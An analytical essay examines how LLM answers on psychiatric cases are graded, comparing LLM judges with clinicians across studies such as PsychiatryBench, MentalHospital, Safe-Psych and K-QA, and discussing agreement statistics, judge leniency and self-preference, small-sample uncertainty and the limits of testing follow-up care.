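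The bias can also raise a score. The models in the audit by Flathers and colleagues cited the FDA in about 20% of their replies and other national regulators in fewer than 0.1%. The researchers used American accounts and wrote in American English, which may partly explain this. If a model and the textbook's author both assume that every patient lives in the United States, their answers will match closely and the model will score well, even though its advice is unsuitable for someone elsewhere.

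Fouda and colleagues suggest adding casebooks and guidelines from Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. These would help with new cases, but to assess whether an answer suits a particular patient, the judge would also need information about where the patient lives and what care is available there.

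## How closely do automatic grades match clinicians' grades?

To check an automatic grader, researchers have clinicians grade some of the same answers and measure how closely the grades agree. Fouda and colleagues published no such check for PsychiatryBench. Other researchers have run one for simulated psychiatric patients, for chatbot replies to people in distress, and for questions doctors ask at work. Their results range from nearly perfect agreement to rankings slightly worse than random, and much of the variation comes from which answers they used and who graded them.

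### How an expert review works

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 practising American physicians compared answers from three general models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and from OpenEvidence, an AI tool made for doctors. The 620 questions were lightly reworded from ones that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. Each physician graded answers to questions from their own specialty, and psychiatry was one of the 30 specialties.

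The physicians didn't know which system had written which answer. They saw two answers side by side, in random order and with identical formatting. About two thirds of them saw no citations, because a system's citation style might identify it.

The physician compared two answers, A and B, on each of five qualities, including accuracy, clinical utility and completeness, using a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A grader comparing two answers doesn't have to decide what a 3 out of 5 means. But the ratings are only relative, so a grader could rate two dangerous management plans "about equal".

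The alternative is to score each answer separately. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), three people with psychiatric training scored replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, again without knowing who or what had written them.

Reviewers then need a way to handle disagreements, called adjudication. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), two raters worked alone and then discussed every disagreement until they settled on one answer. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept only answers that all three experts had scored the same. That produces a very clean set of grades, but it removes the answers that are hard to grade, so any judge tested on the rest looks better.

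Expert review is slow. Badawi and colleagues' raters spent 5 to 10 minutes on each of 1,000 conversations, or roughly 80 to 170 hours in total. They scored ten replies per conversation on seven qualities, so each score took between four and nine seconds. Scoring an answer to a psychiatric case would take longer. PsychiatryBench tests fifteen models on 1,503 open-ended items, which produces 22,545 answers. At two minutes per answer, one psychiatrist would need about 750 hours to grade them all. If three psychiatrists each graded every answer, they would need about 2,250 hours in total.

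### How good are the experts' grades?

Clinicians who agree to grade answers may not be typical. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians for the review by Feng and colleagues, and only 1.2% finished it. OpenEvidence also ran the survey and paid the graders, and its product won on all five qualities. The researchers are not affiliated with the company, and its product also won among physicians without an OpenEvidence account, though by a smaller margin.

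The physicians took a median of 127 seconds per comparison. When two of them compared the same pair of answers, their weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. Feng and colleagues call the higher figures "moderate to high", which seems generous. They also report that the two physicians were within one step of each other about 75% of the time, but a physician who always chose "about equal" would be within one step of every rating except "much better".

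Disagreement among these physicians limits how closely an automatic grader can be expected to match them. A grader that copied one of them perfectly would typically still have a kappa below 0.4 with another.

The physicians also tended to favour longer answers. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. On accuracy, it lost more often than it won when its answer was shorter, by 23 percentage points, but won more often than it lost when its answer was longer, by 2 points. Longer answers may be better in other ways, but length probably doesn't affect factual accuracy that much.

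An expert can also be consistently biased. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, compared three LLM judges with a psychologist who had helped design the scoring system. One reply gave advice about tapering off the antidepressant sertraline. The psychologist gave it 5 out of 5 for safety, while the judges gave it 1 or 2. He later listed among his own biases a tendency to regard advice about medicines as safe unless it named a dose. If the researchers had treated his score as correct, they would have counted the judges' low scores as errors.

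### Judges trained on psychiatric cases

Of these studies, *MentalHospital* comes closest to testing full psychiatric cases. Yang and colleagues built simulated patients from 1,193 anonymized Chinese-language hospital records. The model under test plays the doctor and interviews the patient, orders tests, writes a clinical note, names the disorders and proposes treatment.

The researchers wanted specialists' opinions on five aspects of this work: empathy, interviewing, the clinical note, the diagnostic reasoning and the treatment. They couldn't afford to have specialists grade everything, so they trained five small models to do it, one for each aspect. All five started as Qwen3-8B, an open model. Training had two stages:

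1. Five large models graded thousands of answers against an expert-written rubric. Where enough of them agreed on a score, Qwen learned to reproduce their scores and explanations, using 45,236 examples.
2. Where the large models disagreed, clinicians picked the assessment they thought was best. This gave 3,823 examples of a better and a worse assessment, and Qwen learned to prefer the better one.

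Yang and colleagues then compared several graders with the specialists.

| Grader | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General LLM judge | 0.677 | 22.5% | 0.875 |
| Crowdworkers (non-specialists) | 0.904 | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| Trained evaluator in the same comparison | 0.926 | 72.5% | 0.275 |
| Average of all five trained evaluators | 0.944 | 79.0% | 0.210 |

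The general judge has very low exact agreement with the specialists but a respectable kappa. Of the 40 answers per aspect, it gave the same grade as the specialists on nine, and at least 27 of the other 31 grades were off by a single point. Kappa's quadratic weighting gives nearly full credit for one-point differences.

The general judge also seems to have been a weak baseline. Its three figures are the same as those of the untrained Qwen3-8B on empathy, and the trained evaluator's figures in the third row match those of the empathy evaluator. So the comparison appears to cover only empathy and to use a small model as the general judge. It doesn't show how a leading model would have done. On treatment, the same untrained model had a kappa of 0.819 and exact agreement of 42.5%, and training raised these to 0.948 and 80%.

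Yang and colleagues used a small test of 200 samples, grading one set of answers to 40 new cases for each of the five aspects. On empathy, the trained evaluator matched the specialists on 29 of 40 answers (72.5%), and the crowdworkers matched them on 25 (62.5%). The crowdworkers' rate is well within the 95% confidence interval for the evaluator's rate, which is about 57% to 84%.

The test is also only partly independent. None of the 40 cases appeared in training, which is the most important safeguard, but they came from the medical centre that coordinated the original collection, and the specialists and evaluators used the same kind of rubric. The researchers kept only unanimous grades, so the kappa of 0.944 measures agreement on clear-cut answers and not on the less clear ones, about which psychiatrists often disagree. Yang and colleagues present the evaluators as tools for *MentalHospital*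 alone and acknowledge that they don't fully cover dangers such as escalating self-harm or misuse of medication.

Even so, those 40 treatment plans are some of the best evidence available. Few studies seem to have psychiatrists grade model-written formulations or management plans, and even fewer seem to compare their grades with an LLM judge's. Reese and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Franco D'Souza and colleagues in which human evaluators graded ChatGPT on 100 psychiatric vignettes, but that version of ChatGPT is long out of date. Most of the other evidence comes from different kinds of text.

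### Does GPT-5.5 plan treatment better than psychiatrists?

*MentalHospital* grades every encounter in two ways, by comparing the doctor's work with the patient's hospital record and by using the trained evaluators. Five psychiatrists and three psychology experts also played the doctor so the researchers could compare people with models. MedGemma 4B, in the last column, is a small medical model from Google.

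| Measure | Human experts | GPT-5.5 | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recovered in the interview | 82.4% | 69.1% | 25.7% |
| Tests ordered that are in the record | 91.9% | 23.0% | 9.4% |
| Facts included in the note | 88.7% | 45.4% | 10.7% |
| Diagnostic category | 90.6% | 70.2% | 21.5% |
| Ranking of specific disorders | 83.2% | 49.9% | 3.1% |
| Treatment appropriateness (1 to 5) | 2.96 | 3.48 | 2.91 |

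The first five rows come from the record-based track. The experts lead Baichuan-M2, the strongest medical model, by an average of 37.28 points. GPT-5.5 did slightly better overall and trailed the experts by 35.8 points. Yang and colleagues report the 37.28-point gap as the experts' lead over the strongest model.

Much of this track measures recall, with the hospital record as the reference answer. For tests, recall is the share of the tests in the record that the doctor ordered.

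The record contains whatever tests the hospital ran, and one published example includes a chest X-ray and a recording of the brain's electrical activity for a 24-year-old man with schizophrenia. The prompt told the models to request only necessary tests. A model that therefore skipped a routine X-ray would lose points, so local habits probably explain part of the 69-point gap between the experts and GPT-5.5. Without that row, the experts still lead by about 28 points, which is harder to attribute to local habits.

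Yang and colleagues didn't grade treatment on the record-based track because they had no reference treatment to compare plans against. They recorded only the length of each plan. The scores of 3.48 (for GPT-5.5) and 2.96 came from the trained treatment evaluator, not from clinicians.

MedGemma's score is a good reason to doubt these numbers. MedGemma almost never ranked the right disorders, yet its treatment plans scored 2.91, practically the same as the experts' plans. The evaluator receives the case and a diagnostic conclusion, and uses a rubric to judge whether the treatment fits that conclusion. If the conclusion comes from the model being graded, which seems likely, a sensible plan for the wrong illness could score well.

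The evaluator may also give higher scores to plans written the way models write. A plan gets a 5 only if it describes how to adjust, replace or step up the treatment depending on how the patient responds. A psychiatrist may know this without writing it down. The experts also averaged only 1.22 for empathy, lower than every model listed, which suggests that the evaluators give higher scores when things are put into words. The researchers checked the evaluators only on text written by models, so nobody knows how well they grade plans written by people.

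The evaluator learned from the grades of five large models, one of which was also a GPT model, either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4 (the paper gives both). If that model gives higher grades to plans written in its own style, the evaluator could have learned the same bias.

GPT-5.5's plans may really be more complete than the experts' plans. To find out, psychiatrists would have to grade both without knowing who or what wrote them.

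### Lenient judges and favouritism

Most other comparisons between LLM judges and mental health professionals use replies to people who write to a chatbot or an online forum about their own problems. These replies are shorter than management plans and rarely involve choosing a drug or arranging tests. The results may therefore not carry over to psychiatric cases, but they show which way judges tend to err.

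In *CounselBench*, 100 mental health professionals completed 2,000 evaluations of answers that GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini and human therapists gave to questions from a public forum. The models scored well on several of the six qualities graded, but the professionals often flagged safety problems, especially unauthorized medical advice. LLM judges scored the models' answers higher than the professionals did and missed safety concerns that the professionals had caught. The professionals also wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular failures. They graded 1,080 replies from nine models, and each model had its own consistent pattern of failure.

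Badawi and colleagues found similar leniency when they compared four LLM judges with human experts on seven qualities. The judge's average score was higher than the experts' in 26 of the 28 comparisons. The largest gap was for empathy, where GPT-4o scored replies 0.82 points higher than the experts did.

A lenient judge can still rank answers correctly, so Badawi and colleagues measured ranking separately. For guidance, meaning how well a reply offers concrete next steps, the judges ranked nine models much as the experts did, with intraclass correlations of 0.85 to 0.95. For safety, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.69, partly because the experts gave every model an average of at least 4.46 out of 5, which left little difference to rank. The researchers calculated all these correlations from each model's average scores over 1,000 conversations. Even a correlation of 0.95 therefore shows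 only that a judge can rank models by the overall quality of their guidance, not that it would detect a single dangerous reply.

Judges can differ sharply in leniency. Keeman and Keeman had three judges grade the same 3,000 messages from AI systems in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. The table shows how often each judge scored a relevant message as a failure. Encouraging the user to become dependent on the chatbot is one example of a boundary failure.

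| Type of failure | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of a crisis | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Boundaries | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

In one conversation, a user was holding blades and intended to self-harm. The AI's reply was warm and tried to calm the user, but it offered no emergency resources and didn't involve the parent who was there. Gemini gave the reply 5 out of 5 for crisis handling. Across the roughly 11 crisis messages that the psychologist also graded, Gemini's scores averaged 1.89 points higher than his. The sample is tiny and he is only one expert, but that gap is large for a scale from 0 to 5. GPT and Claude, however, graded advice and boundaries more strictly than he did.

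Judge models may also give higher scores to their own output, which researchers call self-preference. Gemini scored messages written by a Gemini model 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, but its average over all 3,000 messages was also about 0.70 points higher than theirs. Self-preference may therefore account for only a small part of the 0.99, although Keeman and Keeman attribute all of it to self-preference.

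The same adjustment changes how to interpret Claude's scores. Keeman and Keeman conclude that Claude didn't favour its own messages, because it scored them 0.12 points lower than the other judges did. But Claude was the harshest judge, averaging about 0.64 points below the others overall, so it was much less harsh than usual with itself. This could reflect self-preference, or its messages might have been better, leaving the judges less to disagree about. A single difference between averages can't separate a judge's general leniency, the quality of the answers and self-preference.

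### Agreeing on the winner but not the rest

Feng and colleagues gave their three general models the same questions and pairs of answers as the physicians, with the names hidden, and had them rate the same five qualities. Each model therefore graded some of its own answers.

The researchers measured how similar the judges' rankings were to the physicians' using Kendall's tau. It looks at every possible pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

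tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Four systems make six pairs, so if one pair is in the opposite order, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2. The table shows averages over the five qualities.

| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
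|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 63% |
| All three as a jury | −0.07 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 40% |

The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but that agreement covers only three of the six pairs of systems. A judge that ranked OpenEvidence first and reversed the physicians' order for the other three would get a tau of 0, and GPT-5.5's tau was lower than that. GPT-5.5 scored its own answers especially generously on accuracy and clinical utility, while the physicians ranked it last on all five qualities.

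These numbers are imprecise. With only four systems, swapping one pair on one quality changes that quality's tau by 0.33. Some of the physicians' rankings were also nearly ties. On accuracy, for example, Claude's losses exceeded its wins by 1.5% of comparisons and Gemini's by 2.1%, so a judge that ranked Gemini ahead of Claude would be making only a small error. The judges also used the "minimal" thinking setting and might have done better with more reasoning.

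If the same pattern holds for psychiatric cases, an LLM judge might identify a clear leader, but its ranking of the other models wouldn't be very reliable. That matters for PsychiatryBench, where many models have similar scores.

### Do several judges do better than one?

A common response to an unreliable judge is to use several judges, known as a jury. If the judges make different mistakes, the mistakes should partly cancel out.

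Reese and colleagues tested this on replies to users with psychosis, a condition in which people may have delusions or hallucinations. They wrote 16 messages based on published cases and collected a reply to each from four models, for a total of 64 replies. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped them write seven yes/no questions to answer for each reply, such as whether it validates the delusion or fails to suggest professional help. This made 448 judgements.

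The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus. The other two, Qwen and Kimi, had 0.68 and 0.56. The majority vote of all three had 0.74, so adding the two weaker judges did not improve on Gemini alone. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.80 with each other before they discussed their disagreements, so Gemini came close to the agreement between humans.

However, neither human rater had clinical training. The kappa of 0.75 shows that a model can apply questions written with clinicians about as consistently as careful non-clinicians can, but not that it would agree with a psychiatrist. Agreement also varied widely between questions. The jury's kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it encouraged or expanded on the delusion. The second question is harder to answer from the wording alone, and it concerns one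 of the worst faults a reply to someone with psychosis could have.

Averaging scores can hide a failure that a majority vote would catch. Suppose two judges give a reply 2 out of 5 for crisis handling and a third gives it 5. Keeman and Keeman count anything below 2.5 as a failure, so the reply would fail by majority vote but pass with an average of 3. Something similar happened with the self-harm reply above, which averaged more than 3 for crisis handling. A majority vote can also miss a failure if two judges share a blind spot, because they will outvote the third.

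All three of Keeman and Keeman's automatic judges seemed to share the same error. They gave high marks for empathy to warm but empty replies, which the psychologist often gave 1 or 2. No way of combining the judges' scores could correct this error.

Keeman and Keeman trained their own judge. For each quality, they combined the three judges' scores, giving more weight to the judges they trusted more after seeing the psychologist's ratings. They then trained an open model to reproduce the combined scores. It detected 92% of the crises in this combined target and 49% of the failures, up from 22% before training. Its score of 2.5 for the self-harm reply's crisis handling is far more sensible than Gemini's 5, but only scores below 2.5 count as failures, so the reply would still narrowly pass on that measure. The target also comes mostly from the three original judges' scores, so a model can match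 it without matching clinicians.

### How high agreement can hide dangerous answers

Suppose a psychiatrist and an LLM judge each rank 100 management plans from worst to best. Five of the plans are dangerous, and the psychiatrist ranks them lowest. The judge also puts two of them at the bottom, but it places the other three 51st to 53rd from the bottom because they are well written and mostly sound. It ranks the other 95 plans in the same order as the psychiatrist. The rank correlation is still 0.96.

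Now suppose each of them rejects the five plans they ranked lowest.

| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist rejects | 2 | 3 |
| Psychiatrist accepts | 3 | 92 |

The judge and the clinicians agree on 94 of the 100 plans, but the judge accepted three of the five dangerous ones. Agreement is high because 95 of the plans are safe, and accepting three dangerous plans lowers it by only three percentage points. Kappa, at 0.37, is more revealing, but the most useful number is the share of dangerous plans that the judge caught, which is 40%.

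Real judges can also show high agreement that means very little. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether judges gave the same verdict on an answer after it was translated. The answers were about subjects such as finance, not medicine. One judge, Command-A, had safety verdicts that matched 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 because nearly all its verdicts were the same.

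Kappa also has limits when some errors are worse than others. Keeman and Keeman also checked whether their judges could detect when a user was in crisis, an easier task than grading the reply. The psychologist identified a crisis in 12 of 173 messages.

| Judge | Kappa with the psychologist | Crises missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 3 | 8 |
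| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 2 | 15 |

Claude had the lowest kappa but missed the fewest crises. It missed fewer by only one message, which doesn't prove that it is better at detecting them. Still, choosing the judge with the highest kappa would mean choosing the one with the fewest false alarms, even though a missed crisis could lead to a death and a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check.

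## Can these tests show that follow-up is safe over time?

A management plan from a clinician or a model describes the care intended on one day. Psychiatric treatment often lasts for months, during which drugs can fail or cause side effects, patients can stop taking them, and new facts can turn up. A plan that psychiatrists would approve today could be dangerous in three weeks if nobody checks on the patient.

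### What safe follow-up requires

Suppose the woman with bipolar disorder from the earlier example takes lithium and has just started quetiapine. "Review in clinic" would be too vague to protect her. A safe plan needs:

1. A time for review. She comes back in a week, and somebody phones her if she doesn't turn up.
2. Monitoring of the drugs' effects. She has blood tests for her lithium level and kidneys, and someone checks her weight and blood sugar because of the quetiapine.
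3. Triggers for escalation. She and her husband know what to do if she has symptoms of lithium poisoning, and that a plan to kill herself means an assessment the same day.
4. A named person who is responsible. If her lithium result comes back high on a Friday evening, somebody has to see it and act.
5. Revision when new facts arrive. If she mentions at her second visit that she has been taking ibuprofen for her back, the plan has to change.

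Monitoring also has to continue. *LongCounsel-8* (2026), a benchmark for tracking depression across counselling sessions, cites evidence that giving clinicians repeated symptom scores improves treatment results, whereas screening patients once does not. A model can also score sessions fairly accurately and still miss a change over time. Suppose a patient scores 10, 14 and then 18 on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 24. A model that estimates 14 every time is off by less than three points on average, but its estimates don't show that the patient is getting worse.

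### PsychiatryBench's follow-up task

PsychiatryBench has 27 follow-up items from four casebooks. Each has a patient's history and a question, and often a report of what happened after treatment began, such as a new symptom or a laboratory result. Six items add a second report. The model may have to interpret a drug's effects, spot a side effect, judge whether the patient is taking the medicine, or adjust the plan.

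These are useful skills to test, but the model gets the history, all the reports and the question in one prompt and answers once. It doesn't have to decide when to see the patient again before it gets the next report. It also doesn't have to correct its own earlier plan, because someone else chose the treatment in the history.

The judge's instructions include monitoring, safety and referrals, but not a review date or a responsible person. A plan that includes either of these last two gets credit for it only if the textbook's answer also includes it. A harmful addition "may" lower the score, but it doesn't have to.

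Fouda and colleagues included few emergencies, such as active suicidal intent or mania that requires compulsory admission, so a high score on their test is weak evidence that a model would escalate an emergency in time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking scored 90.4 on this task and GPT-5 scored 90.0. GPT-oss scored lowest, at 64.5. The paper's abstract specifically mentions follow-up as an area with substantial gaps, yet the top two models scored higher on it than on diagnosis, treatment or management plans.

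### How much can 27 answers show?

With so few items, luck has a large effect on the average. The usual way to estimate that effect is:

standard error = standard deviation / √N

margin of error = t × standard error

The published results give only averages, so we have to assume a standard deviation. If it is 15 points, the standard error is 15 / √27, or 2.9. For a 95% interval with 27 items, t is about 2.06, so the margin is about 6 points either way, and Sonnet's average over a very large set of similar items could plausibly be anywhere from 84.5 to 96.3. If the standard deviation were 8, the margin would be about 3 points.

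Sonnet and GPT-5 answered the same items, so a fairer comparison uses the difference between their scores on each item. If those differences had a standard deviation of 10, Sonnet's lead of 0.4 points would have a margin of error of about 4 points. If one of Sonnet's answers had scored 75 instead of 90, its average would have fallen by 0.56 points, putting GPT-5 ahead.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the standard confidence intervals work well for benchmarks with thousands of questions but are usually too narrow for those with fewer than a few hundred. The problem is most obvious when a model makes no errors. Suppose psychiatrists read all 27 follow-up answers and find no unsafe plan. The usual standard error for a proportion p of N answers is √(p(1 − p) / N), which is 0 when p is 0. Taken literally, a standard error of 0 would mean the psychiatrists could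 be certain that the model never gives unsafe advice.

A better method is to ask which unsafe rates could plausibly produce 27 safe answers. If a share u of the model's plans are unsafe, then:

chance of N safe answers in a row = (1 − u)^N

When u is 10% and N is 27, the chance is 5.8%, so a model that gives unsafe advice to one patient in ten could still complete the whole task without an unsafe answer. The table shows the value of u at which that chance falls to 5%.

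| Answers, all of them safe | Unsafe rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 6 (the items with a second report) | 39% |
| 27 (the whole follow-up task) | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Bowyer and colleagues discuss the two-sided Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals for this situation. These are slightly more cautious, with upper limits of 12.8% and 12.5% for 27 answers.

All these figures are calculated as if the cases were a random sample of patients, but textbook authors choose cases that teach something. The result of no unsafe plans is also hypothetical, since Fouda and colleagues didn't count them.

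### Noticing what is missing

More items of the same kind would narrow the margins of error, but they wouldn't test whether an AI asks for missing information, because a complete written case already contains the important facts. A doctor following up the woman on lithium has to think to ask about painkillers, since she may not know that they matter.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) includes a criterion for this skill. A model gets the lowest mark if it doesn't seek information it needs to deal with an immediate serious risk. Graders mark the criterion "not applicable" when the task leaves no room to seek or identify missing information. A model can still point out a gap in a PsychiatryBench case, but its score may not reflect this. For the man with the speech, asking about asthma before recommending propranolol would have matched nothing in the textbook's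 answer.

One way to test the skill is to reveal a case in stages, as *CARE-Bench* (2026) does for models that advise patients on how urgently they need care. Scoring only the final, complete version of each case missed errors that models had made earlier. In many replies, models gave advice without first asking for the information they needed.

Telling a model to ask questions may not solve this. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark, MediQ, directly prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse.

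### Safe-Psych

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to psychiatry. Its benchmark, Safe-Psych, contains 1,048 notes on adults admitted to a psychiatric hospital in Romania. A language model translated the notes into English. Each note has up to five sections: symptoms on arrival, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, the psychologist's examination, and other relevant diagnoses. The model under test receives the first section, then the first two, and so on.

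In one example, a woman arrives agitated, hallucinating and convinced that people mean her harm. Her symptoms began after she stopped her treatment, but this doesn't appear until the second section. The test ends once a model names a diagnosis, so a model that does this after the first section is never shown the second.

Two psychiatrists read every note and decided whether it contained enough information for a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made one possible. The model should clarify, meaning ask for specific information, before that section and diagnose from then on. If the full note isn't enough, the model should abstain at the end. The psychiatrists agreed on whether a note was sufficient 90.4% of the time (kappa 0.59), and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

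The researchers tested nine models, first with the whole note and explicit permission to abstain. The table shows the four models they ran five times.

| Model | Diagnosed despite insufficient information | Abstained despite sufficient information | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 14.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 69.0% | 20.7% | 89.7% |
| Med42-v2-8B (a medical model) | 91.6% | 4.8% | 96.4% |
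| Mistral-3.1-24B | 24.0% | 58.3% | 82.3% |

I added the last column because a model that abstained at random, without reading the notes, would have error rates that add up to 100%. Mistral seems far more careful than GPT-5.4 mostly because it abstains more often. Their sums are nearly the same, and neither model is much good at telling which notes lack information. The first column is less certain than the second because both psychiatrists called the information insufficient in only 9% of notes.

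When the models saw the notes in stages and the prompt simply asked for a diagnosis, most of their diagnoses came too early. At the first stage, in cases where the psychiatrists wanted more information, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for it more than half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 10%. The models diagnosed early partly because the prompt asked for a diagnosis, although it also said that more information might follow. When the researchers told the models to diagnose only on sufficient evidence, premature diagnoses became less common, but the models more often failed to diagnose at all.

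Premature diagnoses were also less accurate than those made on time. The psychiatrists read the full note before choosing the earliest section with enough evidence for a diagnosis, and hindsight can make early evidence look stronger than it was. The test therefore probably counts some premature diagnoses as on time.

GPT-5.4 was the judge, with a narrower task than the judge in PsychiatryBench. It recorded whether each reply committed to a diagnosis and whether the reply requested specific information. Fixed rules then turned those two findings into a label. Asking how long the symptoms have lasted counts as a request, but saying "Further evaluation is needed" doesn't.

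To check the judge, three of the researchers labelled 149 replies, including many borderline ones. Against their majority vote, GPT-5.4 had a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for the three labels) of 0.84, while Llama-3.1-8B had only 0.33. GPT-5.4 can therefore classify replies fairly reliably, but the check didn't cover whether the replies were good psychiatry.

Safe-Psych tests whether models wait for facts and ask for them, which is one part of follow-up. All sections of a note come from a single hospital stay, and the task stops at diagnosis, so the models never have to monitor a drug or set a review date. Presacan and colleagues say that the results are not evidence of clinical safety.

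### When the model has to do the asking

Safe-Psych supplies the next section regardless of what the model requests. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had models gather the facts themselves by interviewing people. Their system, PsyCIDRA, uses one model to interview the patient and keep private notes, and another to read the transcript and suggest diagnoses. They compared it with simpler prompts for the same underlying model.

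PsyCIDRA ranked the correct diagnosis first for 49 of 81 simulated patients, and the basic version did so for 42. The researchers also ran interviews with 101 adult volunteers in Iran. Two psychologists read the transcripts and decided whether each supported a diagnosis. PsyCIDRA agreed with them on that question in 39 of 49 cases, and the basic version did so in 34 of 52. The two versions had different volunteers, which could explain some of the gap.

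The psychologists could judge only what the interviewer had brought out. If it never asked a depressed person about past episodes of mania, the psychologists and the model might both diagnose ordinary depression, and the study would count this as agreement. This is a real concern because the psychologists rated PsyCIDRA's diagnostic questioning of the volunteers slightly lower than the basic version's (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5), although they preferred its rapport. The study also didn't assess anyone over time.

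### Changing course

The best evidence on whether models revise their plans comes from outside psychiatry. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 40 courses of hospital treatment with 240 decision points. At each point, each model was given the record so far and had to identify the important evidence, describe the patient's current state and choose the next steps. Across 12 models, the median F1 against a physician-approved reference was 48.4% for evidence, 17.7% for the patient's state and 11.8% for next steps.

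The last figure is so low partly because the scoring is strict. Three physicians who completed 50 of the decision points beat the models' average on next steps by 19 percentage points, which suggests that the physicians scored only about 31%. Even so, the models were much better at identifying a new fact than at choosing what to do about it.

The model Qwen3-14B correctly diagnosed a patient's breast cancer, but it had earlier judged her ready for discharge or follow-up while the laboratory was still examining her breast tissue. The model would have received full marks on a test that graded only the final diagnosis.

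Showing a model its own earlier assessment can also make its next one less accurate. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, had models repeatedly estimate the probability that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When their main model, Qwen3-8B, could see its previous assessment, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. Changing the earlier estimate from 10% to 90%, with the patient's data held constant, raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points.

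The average error also rose in the other seven models they tested, but all eight were fairly small open models. Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at this task to begin with, so a leading model might use its notes better. The risk is still worth testing in psychiatry, where a model that writes "low suicide risk" at the first visit may read that note at the second. PsychiatryBench's follow-up task doesn't show models their own earlier plans, so it can't detect this problem.

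### After the plan

No written test measures whether anyone carries out the plan. "See her in a week" gets the same score whether the clinic has an open appointment on Tuesday or none for two months. The patient may not come, or her blood result may go unread. Even MentalHospital, which uses simulated patients, grades the proposed treatment, not its effects.

The study by Mohammadi and colleagues shows that this part of care can go unrecorded even when the participants are real people. If the interviewer recognized an acute danger, it was supposed to stop the interview, direct the person to human or emergency help and flag the session for review. The records contain the messages and the flags, but not how quickly anyone responded or whether a clinician completed the follow-up.

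Written tests also can't show what happens to the patient, such as whether her mood improves, whether the lithium poisons her or whether she attempts suicide. That requires following real patients, and Fouda and colleagues list prospective clinical trials and strict safety monitoring among the steps needed before clinical use. Such trials would have to be large, because if the model's advice seriously harmed one patient in 100, a trial would need about 300 patients to have a 95% chance of including even one case.

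## Which grading designs catch what similarity misses?

Similarity scoring can miss dangerous advice that the reference answer doesn't mention, and it can penalize a sound plan for differing from one expert's. Researchers have tried other ways to grade open answers, mostly outside psychiatry. These methods use much the same judge models but differ in how much a clinician has to write before grading starts.

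### Checking one statement at a time

The smallest change is to split the reference answer into statements and have the grader check each one instead of forming an overall impression. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) did this with questions that patients had typed into K Health, an online medical service. Physicians answered 201 questions, and a second group of physicians split those answers into 1,589 statements. They labelled 892 of these "Must Have", meaning clinically crucial, and the rest "Nice to Have".

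GPT-4 then decided whether a candidate answer supported each statement, contradicted it or did neither. This produces two scores:

comprehensiveness = Must Have statements supported / all Must Have statements

hallucination rate = number of statements, of either kind, that the answer contradicts

The labels help separate serious omissions from minor ones. In the lithium case, suppose the expert marks involving the husband as Nice to Have and the other seven elements as Must Have. The two plans had identical F1 scores, but the one that leaves out the suicide question covers six of the seven Must Have elements (86%), while the one that leaves out the husband covers all seven.

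Counting contradictions separately can reveal dangerous advice that an overall score would obscure. In K-QA, one physician's answer warned that combining Buspar, an anxiety drug, with the antidepressant Zoloft may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal reaction. A model wrote that the two drugs had no known major interactions, which K-QA counted as a contradiction.

It could do so only because the physician had mentioned the risk. The expert's plan for the woman on lithium doesn't mention painkillers, so the plan that adds ibuprofen scores perfectly on both measures: it supports all of the expert's statements and contradicts none.

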